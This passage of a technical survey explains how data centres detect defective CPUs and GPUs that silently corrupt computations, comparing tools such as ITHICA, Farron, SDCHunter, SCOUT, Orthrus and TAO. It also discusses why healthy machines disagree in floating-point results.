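The emulator, Unicorn, is an imperfect guide because it doesn't model voltage or temperature, and its code is organised differently from a chip's circuits. SiliFuzz found many faults in floating-point and vector instructions, but Unicorn also gives the fuzzer its best feedback on those instructions. The number of faults found there may therefore be due as much to Unicorn's feedback as to the chips.

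### ITHICA: ordinary programs as tests

Short tests like SiliFuzz's also have trouble recreating the conditions under which many defects cause errors. Real programs do this better, but most have no built-in way to check their results. Many also give different results on each run because they use several threads or a network, so their results can't be checked against a stored reference.

ITHICA, a tool that Vavelidou and colleagues built, can detect errors without anyone knowing what the whole program should output. It modifies the program to check its own instructions. For example, where the original program multiplies 2 by 3, the modified program does the multiplication twice and compares the products. If they differ, say 5 and 6, it reports an error and identifies the instruction.

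The method depends on the two multiplications giving different results on a defective chip, as they did in the simulated processor with the stuck signal. In 24% of the errors detected on the servers that the researchers studied most closely, both copies of the instruction were wrong, but in different ways. ITHICA can also deliberately make the conditions for the two copies differ more. When checking a number in memory, it can empty the processor's cache between two reads so that the second comes from main memory. One server's defect was detected only on such a read.

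Vavelidou and colleagues tried ITHICA on more than 3,000 servers that Google had quarantined as suspect or defective. They applied it to cpu-check, a set of Google test programs that already check their own final outputs. The added checks found 39% more defective servers than the original checks. In a separate comparison on servers that both tools had tested for the same length of time, the modified cpu-check found 71 defective servers and SiliFuzz found 42.

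Duplicating the arithmetic made the program take about 2.2 times as long, so the original checks ran less often than usual, which could exaggerate ITHICA's advantage. But the researchers also ran the unmodified program at full speed on 14 defective servers, and it missed four that the added checks had caught. Comparing results less often reduced the running time to about 1.6 times the original and still exposed every server in this group that had failed more than once.

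Many of the 3,000 servers were included because they had failed Google's existing tests, so they were not a random sample. The study is good evidence that duplicating instructions improves a given test program, but it can't show what share of all defective chips ITHICA would find. ITHICA also misses errors that are the same every time. If a core always gets 5 for 2 × 3, both copies of the instruction give 5 and the results match.

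### Farron: spending less time on each chip

Alibaba used to test each processor every three months, giving all 633 of its test programs equal time. One round took 10.55 hours, or about 0.5% of the machine's time. Since most of the programs had never found a fault, Wang and colleagues designed Farron, which gives more time to the programs most likely to find one.

Farron gives priority to test programs that have already failed on the same processor, then to those that have found faults on other processors. It also favours programs that test the features the customer's job uses. The remaining programs get whatever time is left. To heat the chip, Farron runs a demanding program first and then tests all the cores at once. A round of testing takes about an hour.

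Farron also limits chip temperature during normal work to prevent the rare errors that occur only when a chip is hot. If a chip exceeds the current limit, Farron checks its recent temperatures. If more than half were also above the limit, it treats that heat as normal for the job and raises the limit. Otherwise, it slows the job until the chip cools.

In simulated work on defective processors, Farron slowed jobs for less than a second per hour on average, kept the chips below 59°C, and prevented the errors for the hours the simulation lasted. Across six defective processors, it found a larger share of the known errors in one round of testing than the old method did. Testing and slowdowns together took at most 0.145% of a processor's time.

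These results are encouraging, but Wang and colleagues tested Farron on defects they already knew about, which favours a method that relies on past failures. A new kind of defect might show up only in one of the programs that Farron puts last. The temperature limit also gives little protection to a job that always runs hot, because Farron keeps raising the limit. To compensate, Farron tests that job's chip for longer.

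Farron can also keep a processor in use after switching off one or two bad cores. This saves money but is risky for a client, because the remaining cores may have the same defect and need longer tests to reveal it.

### Tests that a client can run

A client who rents whole machines can run some tests without the operator's help. Intel's Data Center Diagnostic Tool takes about 45 minutes to run. According to Intel, it is based on OpenDCDiag, an open-source framework that includes tests built on widely used libraries for matrix arithmetic and data compression. OpenDCDiag feeds its tests random numbers and records the starting point of the random sequence, so engineers can repeat a failed test with the same numbers. It also runs each test as a separate process, so one crash does not end the whole session.

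For the graduate student who rents a hundred computers for twelve hours, 45 minutes of testing would use about 6% of the rental, or roughly $12 of the $200. A chip with Google's median error rate would have only about a 1-in-1,600 chance of failing in that time. The test would mostly catch chips that err often, but those chips also cause most of the errors, so it could still be worth $12.

### Inputs and conditions that nobody tried

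Dixit and colleagues give the example of a core that correctly computes 3 × 5 as 15 but computes 3 × 4 as 10. A test that checks only 3 × 5 will pass this core. Even a long series of tests covers only a tiny share of the possible inputs and conditions.

Operators also have no good way to measure how much their tests cover. Google's engineers reached a point many times where a set of tests stopped finding new defective chips, then ran further tests and found many more. Vavelidou and colleagues know of no accurate measure of how thoroughly a program tests a chip for defects. Existing measures count simulated faults, and nobody has shown that these represent real defects well.

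ByteDance's experience with standard synthetic tests shows that tests for GPUs have the same weakness. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel, which analyses software failures instead of running tests, outperforms the company's test-based methods by 41%.

### Chips that fail after passing

A test shows only how a chip behaves that day. In one of Meta's experiments, engineers ran the same computation on a device once a day. The device gave the right answer for six months and then failed.

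If a chip goes bad at a random moment between tests and fails the next one, the fault goes undetected for half the interval on average. With tests every 180 days, that is 90 days, long enough for about 1.8 errors at Google's median rate if the chip is always busy. With tests every 45 to 60 days, it is about 26 days and half an error. These figures are optimistic because a chip with the median error rate will usually pass its next test.

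### Different tests with the same blind spots

Meta's figures allow a rough estimate of how many defective chips both of its methods missed. For every 100 faults that the two methods found between them, Fleetscanner found 93 and Ripple found 77. Ripple found 70 of Fleetscanner's 93, or about 75%. If the methods were independent, Ripple would also have found about 75% of all the faults, so the total would be 77/0.753, or about 102, and both methods would have missed about two.

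Fleetscanner and Ripple are unlikely to miss faults independently, because Meta adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's. A fault that is hard for one to find is probably hard for the other, just as separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. If so, the real number of missed faults is higher than the estimate.

The ITHICA study shows how far off such an estimate can be. The added checks found 89 servers and the original checks found 64, with 58 in common, for a total of 95. The same calculation gives an estimate of about 98, which would mean that three escaped both. But when Vavelidou and colleagues applied ITHICA to Fleetbench, a set of programs that represents common work in Google's data centres, they found 11 more. Both kinds of check had run in the same program, so neither could reveal a defect that the program never triggered.

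Operators that use the manufacturer's tests, as Alibaba did, have the same problem. A client gains little by choosing two such operators, since both can miss the same kinds of defect.

### When the reference result has the same bug

Even a test that triggers a fault is useless if the reference result is wrong in the same way. Macieira and colleagues describe three ways to check a calculation on random numbers: repeat it later, repeat it on another core, or do it by a different method. Other tests use results that engineers stored in advance. The choice hardly matters for a single defective core, but it matters a great deal for a design bug:

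| Source of the reference result | One defective core | Design bug |
|---|---|---|
| The same core, a moment later | Caught if the answers differ | Missed |
| Another core on the same chip | Caught | Missed |
| A stored result from a chip of the same design | Caught | Missed |
| A stored result from a chip without the bug | Caught | Caught |
| A different method on the same core | Usually caught | Often caught |

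Repeating the Pentium's faulty division on any Pentium with the flaw gives the same wrong answer, but multiplying that answer by the divisor reveals the mistake. OpenDCDiag automatically repeats calculations over time and on different cores, but a test's author has to supply any check that uses a different method.

SiliFuzz keeps only the snapshots that give identical results on all of Google's processor designs, so it avoids adopting one design's mistake as its reference result. But this filter also discards the snapshots that would reveal the mistake. A snapshot containing the Pentium's faulty division would have given different results on a Pentium and a 486, so SiliFuzz would have discarded it, and the Pentium could have passed all the remaining tests. Serebryany and colleagues use the filter to remove hidden sources of randomness, and they were mainly looking for defective chips. An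 operator that also wanted to find design bugs would have to investigate the discarded snapshots.

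## How is a defective chip found while a job is running?

Google noticed 59% of the defective machines on one of its platforms only after they malfunctioned during real work. To catch a defective chip while a job is running, operators can look for crashes that a software bug would be unlikely to cause, or repeat part of the job on other machines and compare the results.

### Crashes concentrated on one core

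Meta's Hardware Sentinel analyses exceptions, which occur when a program attempts something impossible, such as reading from a memory address that doesn't exist. A defective core can cause an exception by miscalculating the address. If exceptions are unusually concentrated on one core, Hardware Sentinel treats that core as a source of silent data corruption. Meta reports that Hardware Sentinel outperforms test-based methods by 41%, but doesn't say what the percentage measures.

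Google uses a similar rule, which Mitra and colleagues describe in more detail, for crashes of the kernel, the central part of the operating system. Google might suspect a core if the machine's kernel crashes at least five times in 30 days, at least 80% of the crashes are on that core, and they occur in at least three different functions. The last condition helps to exclude software bugs, which tend to crash the same function repeatedly. If five crashes occurred on random cores of a 64-core chip, the chance that four or more would be on the same core is about 1 in 53,000.

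Google then tests the suspect cores thoroughly. Over 70% of the cores flagged by the rule caused SDC, fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained uncertain. This is a good success rate for a method that needs no machine time until the final tests, but the rule misses chips that corrupt results without crashing. It can also miss chips on which every core is defective, because the crashes are spread over many cores. About half of Alibaba's faulty processors had defects on every core.

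The approach has worked much less well on GPUs. *SDCs in the Wild* reports that when ByteDance applied Hardware Sentinel's method to its own defective GPUs, the method detected 17.5% of them and never identified which GPU in a job was at fault. One likely reason is that GPUs mostly do arithmetic, where errors are less likely to cause crashes.

### Narrowing a training job down to one machine

In a large training job, engineers may know that something is wrong without knowing where. One GPU's NaN or corrupted gradient reaches all the others within a step, so every machine shows the same symptom.

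Meta's engineers sometimes search for a defective chip by repeatedly halving the group of machines and rerunning a short piece of training, until they have a small group that still produces the NaN. With 1,024 machines, ten halvings would leave one. The search depends on the error reappearing, which Meta warns is not guaranteed.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) presents ByteRobust, a system that needs only two rounds of tests to find a defective machine. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and machine 13 is defective. In the first round, ByteRobust divides them into six groups of four consecutive machines, and each group repeats the training job on a smaller scale. The group with machines 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second round, ByteRobust forms six new groups, each with machines whose numbers are six apart, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and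 19 fails. Only machine 13 was in both failing groups.

Two defective machines can make the result ambiguous. If machines 13 and 20 were both defective, the failing groups would also share machine 14, which is healthy. ByteDance says SDC incidents usually involve a single machine. A bigger problem is that the fault has to appear in both rounds. If a replay triggers it one time in ten, it will appear in both rounds only one time in a hundred. ByteRobust also reduces the number of layers in the model, which may remove the calculation that triggers the fault.

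ByteRobust uses this replay as a last resort. If the loss becomes NaN and the standard hardware tests find nothing, every machine first runs one training step of the same small model, with the same weights and input, and the system compares the outputs bit by bit before trying the replay. In 19 jobs with at least 9,600 GPUs each, only 1.23% of failures required the two-round replay. Removing a machine that had reported a fault, restarting the job, or undoing a recent code change resolved about 64% of failures.

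### SDCHunter: repeating the original steps

*SDCs in the Wild* describes SDCHunter, a later ByteDance system that keeps the original model and data because a defective GPU may fail only on them. After a suspicious event, such as a jump in the loss or an unexplained crash, SDCHunter returns to the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state.

Suppose the job has eight groups of GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model. Normally every group processes different text. SDCHunter arranges them into two replicas of four groups and gives both replicas the same text, so each group has a counterpart that should produce exactly the same bits. Within a group, the model's layers are divided into several stages that run on separate GPUs, and each stage passes its results to the next. SDCHunter hashes these results. If the hashes of two counterparts match after the second stage but differ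 after the third, one of them made an error in the third stage.

If there is no majority to show which replica is wrong, SDCHunter runs a third on spare machines believed to be healthy and compares all three. It then removes the suspicious group, and training resumes on the remaining machines. This first phase replays fewer than 100 steps, and the job is running again within an hour.

The second phase takes place away from the job. The suspicious group and a healthy one repeat the step that went wrong, and SDCHunter compares hashes layer by layer until it finds the first result that differs. Later differences are less informative, because a healthy GPU that receives a wrong number will pass on wrong results too. Each result can be traced to the GPU that produced it, so the first difference identifies the defective one. Engineers confirm this by replaying the same work on that GPU many times,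 which adds less than an hour.

This is similar to how a referee finds the first disputed step in a delegated computation. However, a referee executes that step itself, whereas SDCHunter relies on another replica to show which result is right.

SDCHunter uses two phases because detailed checking is slow:

| Where the system computes hashes | Extra running time |
|---|---|
| When GPUs exchange data | 4.3% |
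| After every layer | 36.6% |
| After every GPU operation | 683.9% |

Checking every operation on the whole cluster would make a replay take almost eight times as long. The faster checks narrow the search first, so only a few GPUs need the slower ones.

The comparison also requires bitwise determinism, so ByteDance fixes the order of operations and communication during all normal training as well as replays. It measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per step, and engineers needed 70% less time for debugging. Other companies might see a larger slowdown, because ByteDance had to rewrite some of its GPU code to achieve this result.

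### Twenty-three defective GPUs

ByteDance's engineers studied 23 of their defective GPUs in detail. Thirteen had caused trouble in training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests based on real jobs.

The symptoms often looked like software bugs. In one case, a GPU made an error while sorting tokens among different parts of a model. The program stopped only later, when two tables had different sizes, so the error message pointed to code that was correct. In another case, engineers started the same training run ten times from one checkpoint, and the loss jumped in six of the runs, at different steps. A software bug would usually have appeared at the same step each time, so the engineers suspected the hardware.

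Four of the GPUs first showed errors in matrix multiplication. The engineers tested these four with six number formats:

| Number format | GPUs with wrong results |
|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 4 of 4 |
| 64-bit floating point | 2 of 4 |
| TF32 (a shortened 32-bit format) | 2 of 4 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 2 of 4 |
| BF16 and FP16 (16-bit floating point) | 0 of 4 |

All four GPUs would have passed a test that multiplied matrices only in 16-bit formats, which are common in AI training. They could still damage a training run, because parts of it use 32-bit numbers.

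The errors differed in other ways too. In 32-bit multiplications, two GPUs gave wrong results for every range of inputs the engineers tried, while a third failed only for certain ranges, and its errors were tiny, averaging below 0.001. Another GPU got every 64-bit multiplication wrong and took 50 times as long as normal. Temperatures, clock speeds and memory error counts were no different from those on healthy GPUs, so the usual monitoring gave no warning.

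The engineers also measured how often each GPU produced a wrong result when it replayed the work that had triggered the alarm. The rates ranged from 100% to 0.000001%, or one replay in 100 million. Even if a test repeated that work a thousand times a second, a GPU with the lowest rate would take about 28 hours on average to make one error.

When the engineers added heavy monitoring to record intermediate results, the error rates of two GPUs fell, but the monitored runs also produced NaNs that hadn't appeared before. The engineers think the monitoring changed the timing of the work inside the chip. Ma and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a defective machine pause more often. SDCHunter's second phase could therefore hide the fault it is meant to locate, which is one reason to repeat it many times.

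ByteDance also recorded when the confirmed faults first appeared:

| When the GPU first showed SDC | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In tests before deployment | 25% |
| In the first two months | 25% |
| Later, within six months | 10% |
| Around a year after deployment | 40% |

*SDCs in the Wild* attributes the late faults to wear. The GPUs' manufacturer suggested that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance, and error rates typically rose once a GPU had started to fail. Google's engineers, however, do not expect ordinary ageing to be the main cause of their test escapes. The dates alone don't prove wear, because a GPU that errs very rarely could have been flawed from the start and run for a year before anyone noticed. The rising error rates are better evidence that at least some of the GPUs were deteriorating. Either way, a GPU that passes its tests on arrival may need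 replacing a year later.

### How much SDCHunter finds

SDCHunter had handled 40 SDC incidents when its developers submitted their paper. They compared it with other methods on GPUs from real incidents:

| Method | Share of defective GPUs detected |
|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% |
| Standard hardware diagnostics | 30% |
| PEPPA-X, which searches for inputs sensitive to errors | 37.5% |
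| Watching the loss and the size of the gradient | 25% |
| Checking the optimizer's records for impossible values | 50% |
| SDCHunter | 100% |

Even the best of the three offline tests, PEPPA-X, missed more than 60% of the GPUs. But the comparison favours SDCHunter. All the percentages correspond to whole numbers of GPUs out of 40, which suggests that the sample consisted of the 40 defective GPUs SDCHunter had found. If so, its score of 100% was guaranteed. The stress tests may also look worse than they are, because operators may already have removed the GPUs that such tests catch.

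A separate experiment avoids this problem by injecting errors. SDCHunter detected 91% of them, on average three steps after they occurred, compared with 16% and 127 steps for monitoring the loss.

In production, however, SDCHunter begins its diagnosis only after a person or an automated check detects an anomaly. Most of the defective machines that Ma and colleagues studied left the training loss almost unchanged, so a machine like these could train a model for months without triggering a replay.

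### Gemini's suspicious steps

Google also uses replay when it trains its Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that engineers combined replay with tests on idle machines and kept spare machines ready to take over. Finding a faulty machine could still take many hours, and the engineers then had to repeat many possibly corrupted steps.

For the next generations, Google automated the process. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), by Google's Gemini Team, the system immediately repeats any training step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums of intermediate results from each chip. When a chip starts making intermittent errors, the system usually identifies it within a few minutes and removes it from the job.

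The system replayed about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those replays revealed a real hardware error. In a million steps, that would be 2,500 replays and 150 hardware errors, or about one error per 6,700 steps. The other 2,350 replays would be false alarms, but each would add only about one step of computation, so it is sensible to replay a step on weak evidence.

The 150 errors are a minimum, since the system doesn't replay steps that look normal. A replay can also miss an error if the same chip repeats the work and makes the same mistake, as Facebook's core 59 did when computing 1.1⁵³. *Gemini 2.5* does not report whether the replay runs on different chips.

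### Checking without waiting for an alarm

Some systems check small samples of a job even when nothing seems wrong. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) presents one for AI training. Between training steps, SCOUT has several GPUs run the same layer of the model with the same input and random numbers. Each GPU reduces its result to a 64-bit hash, and any GPU whose hash differs from that of a strict majority becomes a suspect.

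These checks add little work because they cover only a small part of the computation. For a model with 50 layers, running one layer on three inputs every 20 steps adds about 0.3% to the work. In tests on 16 GPUs, SCOUT identified the affected GPU in all 344 cases of one set of injected errors and raised no false alarms in 30 runs without errors, but the injected errors were present when SCOUT checked. At Google's median error rate, a training run the size of Llama 3's would contain about 19 wrong outputs, and checks covering 0.3% of the work would encounter 0.06 of them on average. Such sampling is therefore much better at finding chips that err constantly than at protecting a particular result.

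*Orthrus* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to ordinary cloud programs on CPUs. It divides a program into two parts. One part, which is usually much smaller, handles customers' data, for example by storing or looking up a bank balance. The other receives requests and decides which operation to run. Orthrus repeats selected data operations on another core, with the same input and memory contents, and stops the program if the results differ. In the rest of the program, it uses checksums to check that the data has not changed.

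In tests with four programs, Orthrus increased running time by about 4% and memory use by 25%. Running a complete second copy of each program on another server roughly doubled both. The share of injected corruptions that Orthrus detected depended on how many cores did the checking:

| Cores used for checking | Corruptions detected |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 2 | 91% |
| 4 | 96% |

With as many checking cores as the program used, Orthrus detected at least 97% of each type of error, nearly as many as the complete copy. Most of the errors that only the complete copy caught were in the part of the program that decides what to do. For example, if a defective core looks up a balance instead of updating it, Orthrus repeats the lookup, gets the same answer, and misses the error.

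When Orthrus can't check everything, it favours operations that it hasn't checked recently, on the assumption that a core that gets a function wrong once will keep getting it wrong. That assumption may be too optimistic, because the failing instructions that Vavelidou and colleagues studied often gave correct results nearly everywhere in a program. The second core is also in the same server and may be on the same chip. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Orthrus misses an error if both cores corrupt the data in the same way.

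### What a comparison between replicas can establish

Comparing replicas reveals a device that differs from the others, but it identifies the faulty one only if most of the replicas are healthy. If three replicas out of five return the same wrong result, a majority rule will flag the two healthy ones as faulty. Wang points out that SCOUT can't tell that a value is wrong if most of the GPUs share it, and can't detect an error common to all of them.

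SDCHunter has the same limit. Its developers assume that at least one replica is healthy during each diagnosis, which closely resembles the one-honest-server assumption. They consider this safe because defective GPUs are rare and fail independently. That argument is good for manufacturing defects, but not for design or library bugs, which the replicas would normally share.

A match still helps engineers explain a jump in the loss. If both replicas reproduce the jump exactly, a single defective GPU is an unlikely cause, and the engineers can investigate the data, the model and the software. OpenAI's `torch.sum` bug could have produced such a match. So could a design bug in the GPU, which the engineers might then mistake for a software problem.

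These methods therefore reduce a client's risk of a wrong answer by less than the share of chip errors they catch. In the earlier example of a one-hour job and a shared library bug, checks that caught and corrected 90% of chip errors would cut one server's chance of a wrong answer from 1.8 to about 1.1 in a million. The chance that two servers were both wrong would stay at almost exactly 1 in a million.

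If SDCHunter's developers suspect that all the replicas are wrong in the same way, they fall back on machines known to be good and on the manufacturer's diagnostics. This helps if the replicas happen to have similar defects, but not if the machines thought to be good have the same design bug as the replicas.

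## Should the servers be identical or different?

Servers of the same design can share its bugs, so a client has good reason to hire servers that are as different as possible. But different servers often disagree even when all of them are working correctly, and the client can't easily tell such a disagreement from a fault.

### Why healthy machines disagree

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. A computer that adds the two small numbers first gets 0.0043. Adding 1 gives 1.0043, which is slightly closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the computer rounds it up to 1.0078. A computer that starts with 1 + 0.0016 rounds the result to 1, then adds 0.0027 and rounds to 1 again. The answers differ, although neither computer has made a mistake. In 32-bit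 arithmetic, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but the order still matters for 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2.

Longer sums can have many correct answers. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A GPU running a language model adds up thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on how the software divides the work among the GPU's cores. Suppose a GPU has eight cores and eight requests to process. Each core can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. With only one request, this method would leave seven cores idle, so the software may instead split the list into eight parts, one for each core, and then add the eight partial sums. This changes the order in which the same numbers are added.

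Answers vary mainly because the batch size changes. Many people instead blame the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish, but Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same bits every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also attributes the variation to changing batch size in SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

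Other differences between servers have the same effect. GPU models differ in their number of cores and in their circuits for multiplying matrices, so the fastest way to divide a sum on one may be slow on another. A new version of a library may also divide a sum differently.

These tiny differences matter when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it wrote a different word and continued from there. Thinking Machines sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

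Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, one model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. In 32-bit arithmetic, its accuracy didn't vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the same prompt can still produce different tokens when run alone than when run in a batch.

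### Sending copies to equivalent computers

Scientists who use volunteers' computers have long had this problem. Research projects use the BOINC software to send jobs to home computers, often sending copies of each job to several machines. BOINC's *Job replication* describes three ways to compare the results. A project can choose its compiler and mathematical libraries so carefully that every machine returns the same bits, but this is difficult and usually slows the program down. It can accept results that agree within a tolerance. Or it can send the copies only to computers that should return identical bits.

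A tolerance doesn't work for every program. BOINC's *homogeneous redundancy* calls some programs "divergent" because a tiny numerical difference can grow into an unpredictably large one. Many physical simulations behave this way. If two healthy computers can return completely different results, a tolerance wide enough to accept both would also accept most errors.

*Homogeneous Redundancy* (Taufer, Anderson and colleagues, 2005) presented the third method for molecular simulations. BOINC can send the first copy of a job to any computer, but it sends the remaining copies only to computers with a similar processor and operating system. This rule doesn't cover GPU programs, so BOINC has a separate rule, described in its *Homogeneous App Version*, that all copies of a job must use the same version of the program.

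valterc (2014), in *Validation problems (update)*, gives an example from a BOINC project that valterc administers. Results from Windows computers differed slightly from those of other machines, and the project was rejecting correct answers. The administrators divided the computers into two groups, Windows and everything else, and compared results bit by bit within each group.

Matching computers in this way works well against defective chips, since two similar computers still have separate chips, but it makes design bugs more dangerous. Suppose 30% of the volunteers have a processor design that gets a certain job wrong. If BOINC sends two copies to random computers, both go to this design 9% of the time, and the project accepts a wrong answer. Another 42% of the time, only one copy does, and the results disagree. If BOINC always matches the processor design, both copies go to the flawed design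 30% of the time, and the results never disagree.

### Fixing the order of additions

Providers can instead write software that always adds in the same order. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations that add up numbers in a language model so that the order no longer depended on the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new operations and 42 seconds with an improved one. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes keeping the fast operations. The model generates tokens in the usual way, then recalculates them in a fixed order before the user sees them. If a token differs, the system goes back and continues from the recalculated one.

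These methods make answers repeatable on one type of GPU with one version of the software. That is enough for a system like ByteDance's SDCHunter, which needs healthy replicas to match bit for bit, but the replicas still share a chip design.

Verde, which applies refereed delegation to neural networks, lets the servers use different GPUs. Its RepOps library fixes the order of the arithmetic in each operation. To multiply two matrices, a program calculates each number in the result by adding a list of products. RepOps always adds these products from first to last, but it lets the GPU calculate different numbers in the result at the same time and in any order. Arun and colleagues also rewrote functions such as exponentials and sines, because different hardware may calculate these differently. Their demonstration gives the same results for some Llama models on a CPU and a GPU.

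When two servers disagree about a training run, Verde's referee first finds the training step where they diverged. The servers save checkpoints during training and send the referee a hash of each. They then repeat the disputed part with more closely spaced checkpoints. With 20 checkpoints at each level, a server repeats at most about 5% of the training (1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + …).

The referee then compares hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step (a matrix multiplication, for example) to find the first operation where the servers differ. If they disagree about which operation comes next or which input it uses, the referee can settle the dispute without doing any arithmetic. Otherwise it runs that operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

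Keeping the order fixed leaves some of a GPU's cores idle. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer RepOps took than PyTorch with NVIDIA's own library:

| Model and GPU | Extra time to run the model | Extra time to train it |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT, A100 | 84% | 312% |
| Llama with 1 billion weights, T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama with 1 billion weights, A100 | 58% | 67% |
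| Llama with 8 billion weights, A100 | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Two servers training the smaller Llama model on A100s would therefore use about 3.3 times as much GPU time as one ordinary run, and about 9.5 times as much on T4s. The RepOps and PyTorch runs both used 32-bit numbers. Companies usually run models in faster 16-bit formats, so switching to RepOps would slow them down more than the table suggests. The version of RepOps in the paper also runs a job on only one GPU per server, which rules out large training runs.

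BOINC and Verde both compare results bit by bit, but the replicas have different things in common:

| Method | Must be the same | May differ |
|---|---|---|
| BOINC's matching | Type of processor and operating system | The individual chip |
| Order independent of batch size | GPU type and software | The individual chip and the number of other requests |
| RepOps | The definition of each operation | The individual chip and its design |

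If one server's GPU design has a bug, a server with a different design can expose it. But if RepOps itself has a bug like the one in PyTorch's `torch.sum`, both servers and any referee that uses RepOps will produce the same wrong result. A client could reduce this risk by asking a second team to reimplement the operations from the same definitions. Because the definitions specify every rounding, the two versions should agree exactly. Any difference would reveal a bug in one of them, but an error in the definitions would remain in both.

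### Accepting small differences

The alternative is to let each server add in whatever order suits its hardware and to accept results that are close enough. The servers can then have different chips, libraries and compilers, and so share fewer faults. However, Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs can still fail on the same inputs.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a neural network. One server runs the model and publishes its result. Anyone with similar hardware can rerun it and challenge the result if the difference is too large. The two sides then narrow the dispute to a single operation, much as in Verde, but they look for the first difference above the tolerance instead of the first different hash.

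The tolerance comes from either theory or measurement. In theory, rounding can change a sum of *n* numbers by at most

(*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*) × (the sum of their sizes, ignoring signs),

where *u* is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. This assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors are random instead, they partly cancel, and a bound of about 4*u*√*n* times the sum of the sizes holds with at least 99.93% confidence.

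Yao and colleagues set the measured tolerance by running each model on 50 inputs on four types of GPU, recording the largest differences for each operation, and multiplying them by three. On language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds.

Suppose that an operation adds 4,096 numbers, each equal to 1 or −1 before rounding errors enter the calculation. The three tolerances would be roughly:

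| Tolerance | Largest error accepted |
|---|---|
| Worst case | 1 |
| Random rounding errors | 0.06 |
| Measured differences, times three | 0.0002 to 0.002 |

If a defective chip adds 0.01 to the total, the result passes under both theoretical tolerances but fails under the measured one. If the chip adds 0.0001, the result passes under all three. On Alibaba's defective CPUs, 99.9% of the errors in 64-bit floating-point results changed the value by less than 0.02%. With random signs, the total in this example is typically about 64 in size, so errors like these would change it by less than about 0.013 and pass both theoretical checks. GPUs using shorter formats would probably make larger relative errors, because fewer of the bits in those formats have little effect on the value.

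### Errors smaller than the tolerance

Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, measured which errors a BF16 check misses when it tolerates small differences. The check added up each row of a matrix product and compared the total with one calculated from the original matrices. Khosla set the tolerance so that a healthy GPU would raise about one false alarm per million multiplications, then flipped bits in the product. The check caught 304 of 400 single flips in the exponent but none of the 600 errors in the three least significant bits, which changed numbers by roughly 0.4% to 3%.

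A second server would do better because the client could compare each number instead of row totals. But neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so a wrong last bit looks exactly like a rounding difference.

Real defects can cause errors this small. Ma and colleagues' own check flagged only one of their 15 defective machines, and Khosla notes that they attribute the misses to errors small enough to pass as rounding. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) gives this explanation some support but doesn't rule out that most of the defects were outside the matrix multiplications. If a bit flips partway through a long sum, later additions can mask the error, so its effect may be much smaller than one would expect from the flipped bit.

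Yao and colleagues tried to change models' answers by altering every operation as much as the tolerance allowed. They never succeeded with the measured tolerances. On Qwen3-8B, a language model, they succeeded in up to 2.4% of attempts when the tolerance was the bound for random rounding errors, and in up to 12.6% when it was the worst-case bound.

The result for measured tolerances is less reassuring than it sounds, because the attacks targeted tokens picked at random from a wide range of probabilities. Even in the easiest group, the target was usually far less likely than the top token. On Qwen3-8B, the failed attacks still improved the target's odds against the top token by a factor of about 2.2 on average, which would be more than enough to reverse a near tie such as "know" against "have". However, Yao and colleagues propose a fixed rule for choosing between nearly tied tokens. The attacks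 were also carefully optimised, and a defective chip would rarely make thousands of small errors that all favour the same wrong token. So for most answers from a finished model, an error below the measured tolerance is probably harmless.

TAO's tolerance depends on the largest difference between any two calibration machines. If one of them has a defective chip or a design bug, its errors become part of the accepted range. The same can happen when a new type of GPU causes false alarms and the operator widens the tolerance to include it.

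The settings TAO requires slow the server that runs the model only slightly (0.3% for Qwen3-8B). A dispute required the challenger to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as running the model once. But an error goes unnoticed unless somebody runs the model a second time. Yao and colleagues save money by checking only some of the results, such as 5%, and penalising servers that fail. Like the deposits in *BoLD*, these penalties can deter cheating but can't prevent a defective chip's errors, and at that rate 95% of the chip's wrong answers would go unchecked.

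### Looking for differences over many tokens

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens in a language model's answer with those a second machine would have chosen. The client gives the server a random seed, so the second machine can use the same random numbers. The second machine reads the finished answer and computes its own choice of token at each position. Over 98% of the tokens usually match. When one doesn't, the method measures how much higher the second machine scored its own token than the server's, and it averages this difference over many tokens.

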